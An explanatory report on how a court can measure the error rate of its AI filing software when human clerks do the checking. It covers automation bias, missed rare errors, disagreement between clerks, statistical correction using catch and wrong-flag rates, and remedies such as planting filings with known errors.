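Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much, even when there are signs that it is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people on a task much like a clerk's. Participants checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The screen attributed the figures to AI, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in them.

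Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could not spot without understanding the rules on which figures count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A court should worry most about these errors, because a clerk who doesn't understand the new fee rule will approve the unpaid filings.

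Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so the difficulty of the task may explain some of the missed errors. Trials that vary the advice isolate its effect better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

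Experience only partly protects human checkers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

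The advice in both studies was wrong far more often than the court's software. The AI in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had an error rate closer to the software's, with wrong answers in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

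That is somewhat reassuring for the court, whose clerks know filings well. But people in a trial know they are being studied, and a clerk who has confirmed hundreds of correct answers in a row may be less careful.

### Missing errors because they are rare

When people rarely find what they are looking for, they become more likely to decide that it isn't there. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in visual searches in 2005. A later study by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), found it in newly trained airport screeners.

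*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the proportion in advance.

Taking a majority vote made this worse. If each of three people has a chance p of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

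p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each checker is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. When each is right just under 50% of the time, as in this experiment, the majority does slightly worse than a single checker.

The court can't assume the 51.1% applies to its clerks, because the students were not experts and were checking images of cells, not filings. But the software's errors, at 2% of filings, are rarer than the cancerous cells were. A clerk who decides each filing before seeing the software's answer has an easier job, because she is looking for defective filings rather than software errors. If 15% of filings are defective, she finds one or two a day, while a clerk who only confirms the software's answers might find one error a week.

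### Disagreeing about the right answer

Careful reviewers can also reach different answers. The human annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* disagreed roughly one time in nine. At that rate, reviewers would disagree far more often than the court's software makes errors.

Benefits agencies have long had trouble making reliable decisions. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 agencies handled nearly half of food-assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. A trial with Colorado's labour department shows that staff within an agency also differ from one another. In the trial, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for 200 past unemployment claims, with AI help in alternate weeks. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, and six quality reviewers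 compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them.

Without AI, the reviewers strongly preferred most adjudicators' work to that of two colleagues, but this gap disappeared when they used AI. The trial found no sign of automation bias, as adjudicators used the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and their edits generally improved it. The comparison covers very few people, and only the questions they wrote, not their decisions on claims. It also doesn't show how often two quality reviewers would give the same verdict.

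Differences between the court's clerks can look like a change in the software. Suppose a strict clerk and a lenient clerk each check 100 filings a month. The strict one reports errors in 4% and the lenient one in 1%, so together they report five filings with errors. If the lenient clerk goes on leave and the strict one checks all 200, the total rises to eight, even though the software hasn't changed. The court should record who made each check and assign filings to clerks at random.

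### What the mistakes do to the estimate

Two numbers describe a checker. The catch rate, s, is the share of real errors that the checker reports. The wrong-flag rate, f, is the share of right answers that the checker reports as errors. If the true error rate is p, the reported rate is, on average:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If checkers catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct outputs, they will report an error rate of 0.80 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.6%, when the true rate is 2%. The table shows how this affects the court's alarm, which sounds at nine or more reported errors in 200 checks.

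| Quality of checking | Reported when 2% are wrong | Reported when 4% are wrong | False alarms, as a share of months | Chance a month of detecting the fall to 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2% | 41% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 8% | 45% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2% | 14% |

When errors double, imperfect checkers still report a rise, but one smaller than the true rise. The true rise is two percentage points, but the better clerks report a rise of about 1.6 points and the worse clerks report one point.

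The worse clerks report exactly the right figure when accuracy is normal, because the errors they miss and the right answers they flag happen to cancel out. A manager would see nothing wrong. But when accuracy falls, the court takes about seven months on average to notice, instead of 2.5.

Wrong flags from the better clerks set off a false alarm in about one month out of 13. Raising the limit to ten errors would halve the false alarms but cut the chance of detecting the fall to 32%.

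### Correcting the estimate

If the court knows how often its clerks make each kind of mistake, it can work backwards to the true error rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula for a failure rate:

true error rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For the better clerks, the formula gives (2.58% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 2%. It works only if checkers are more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when these two rates, s and f, are close. Even with the clerks who catch 50% of errors, the estimate's margin of error would roughly double, because the court has to divide by 0.49.

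**The court has to measure s and f.** To do that, it needs filings whose right answers it already knows, including enough that the AI system got right and enough that it got wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the rates for an AI judge was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected results came out below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in s and f as well as in the reported rate. The paper is about AI judges, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

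When errors are rare, the wrong-flag rate, f, needs particular care. If the court assumes that f is 1% when it is really 1.5%, it will estimate an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 1.4%. If it assumes that the clerks catch 80% of errors when they catch 70%, its estimate of 2% will be closer to the true rate, which is then 2.3%.

A second clerk can remove most of this difficulty by rechecking every filing that the first clerk flags. Rechecking five flags a month takes less than half an hour. If the second clerk removes all the wrong flags, f falls to zero, and the court can estimate the true error rate by dividing the confirmed error rate by the catch rate. In this example, that is 1.6% / 0.80 = 2%.

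Rechecking only flagged items does not catch the errors that the first clerk missed. The formula is also of little use for a month in which weak checkers report no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an AI judge that reports a near-zero error rate but misses most faults, so its reported rate is a poor guide to the true one.

A checker's measured error rates must also hold for the cases where they are applied. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an AI classifier's catch rate and wrong-flag rate on 164 labelled pairs from scientific peer reviews, then used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the rates held for one type of pair. A court would take a similar risk if it measured its clerks' error rates on ordinary filings and applied them to emergency petitions.

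### When attention fades

Suppose that in January the software is wrong on 2% of filings and the clerks catch 80% of the errors. By December the software is wrong on 4%, but the clerks have grown used to good results and catch only 40%. If they still wrongly flag 1% of right answers, the reported rates are:

January: 0.80 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.6%

December: 0.40 × 4% + 0.01 × 96% = 2.6%

Errors have doubled from 200 to 400 a month, but the court's chart is flat. A running total would not reveal the increase, because the number of flags each month hasn't changed. Neither would the correction formula if the court still used January's catch rate, since it would again estimate the true error rate at about 2%. If the clerks also made fewer wrong flags as they paid less attention, the reported rate would fall, and the manager might take this as a reason to cut the checks.

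### Remedies and their cost

The court's clerks already record their own answer before they see the software's, which is the simplest protection against automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimate. Across 560 assessments, they moved from the right side of a clinical cut-off to the wrong side 38 times, and from wrong to right 29 times. Keeping the first estimate would have preserved a label that the AI had not influenced.

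*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public in a similar test. The Academy group followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

Seeing the AI's answer afterwards can still improve the final decision. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. The court can therefore use the clerk's first answer for its accuracy estimate and let her reconsider before anyone acts on the filing. The main drawback is that deciding a filing from scratch takes longer than confirming an answer.

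If a clerk who answers first is right on 97% of filings, she will disagree with the software on about 4.9% of them, or ten in 200, and most of those disagreements will be her mistakes. Adding a second clerk who is equally accurate but makes different mistakes, and a third for disputes, would bring the estimated software error rate back to about 2%. Settling ten disputes takes less than an hour a month.

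This takes much less time than having two clerks check all 200 filings independently and a third settle their disputes, which would add at least 17 hours. But having a second clerk check every filing also finds errors where the first clerk wrongly agreed with the software. If each clerk independently catches 80% of errors, together they will catch 96%. The gain will be smaller if both have misunderstood the same rule. As a compromise, the court could have a second clerk check a random 50 of the filings on which the first clerk and the software agree, which would take about four hours.

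The court can measure the clerks' catch rate by mixing in old filings with known errors, made to look like the rest. Checking ten a month would take 50 minutes, plus the time to prepare them. If the clerks caught 40 of 50 over five months, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%. In the December example, they would catch about four in ten instead of eight, revealing the problem that didn't show on the flat chart.

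The planted errors need to resemble real ones. If the court planted only swapped digits, it could measure a catch rate of 82% even while its clerks missed most errors about the rules, as participants in Beck and colleagues' study did. The court should report results by type of error and leave planted filings out of its accuracy estimate.

Planted cases can also keep people alert. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of a medical-labelling app. A third of the images had known answers, and users got immediate feedback on them. The rest needed labels, and a fifth of those showed cancerous cells. When a fifth of the known images were cancerous too, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A court that copied this design would add 100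 known filings to its 200 live ones, or about eight hours of work a month, and would need second clerks to deal with the extra false alarms.

Clerks need written rules for borderline cases, such as a signature in the wrong box, and somebody has to update them after each dispute or change in the law. This takes a few hours of a senior clerk's time. But participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had the rules in front of them and still missed most of the errors that depended on those rules, so the court should also test whether its clerks can apply the rules it writes.

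Beck and colleagues found that people marked fewer figures incorrect when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. A court can avoid this bias with a form that requires the same amount of work whichever answer the clerk gives. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but it was only 75 pence.

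**Enough time.** In the same experiment, people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors, after the analysis allowed for other differences between them, but they also rejected more correct answers. Nobody assigned them to work slowly or quickly, so more careful people may have taken longer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* followed wrong advice about as often under time pressure as without it, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

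The Colorado trial suggests that ordinary working conditions may lower the quality of people's work. Quality reviewers compared questions that adjudicators wrote without AI in the trial with those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the trial questions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including the lack of a backlog, more expert participants and the effect of being in a study. A test that clerks know about could therefore overstate how well they check on a busy day.

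*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits, recommends dedicated staff with the time, training and support to overturn AI decisions, but acknowledges that there is little research on what that training should contain. Allowing ten minutes per filing instead of five would raise the court's 200 checks from 17 hours a month to 33. If the court can't spare the extra hours, it can plant errors to test whether its clerks would do better with 100 careful checks than with 200 quick ones.
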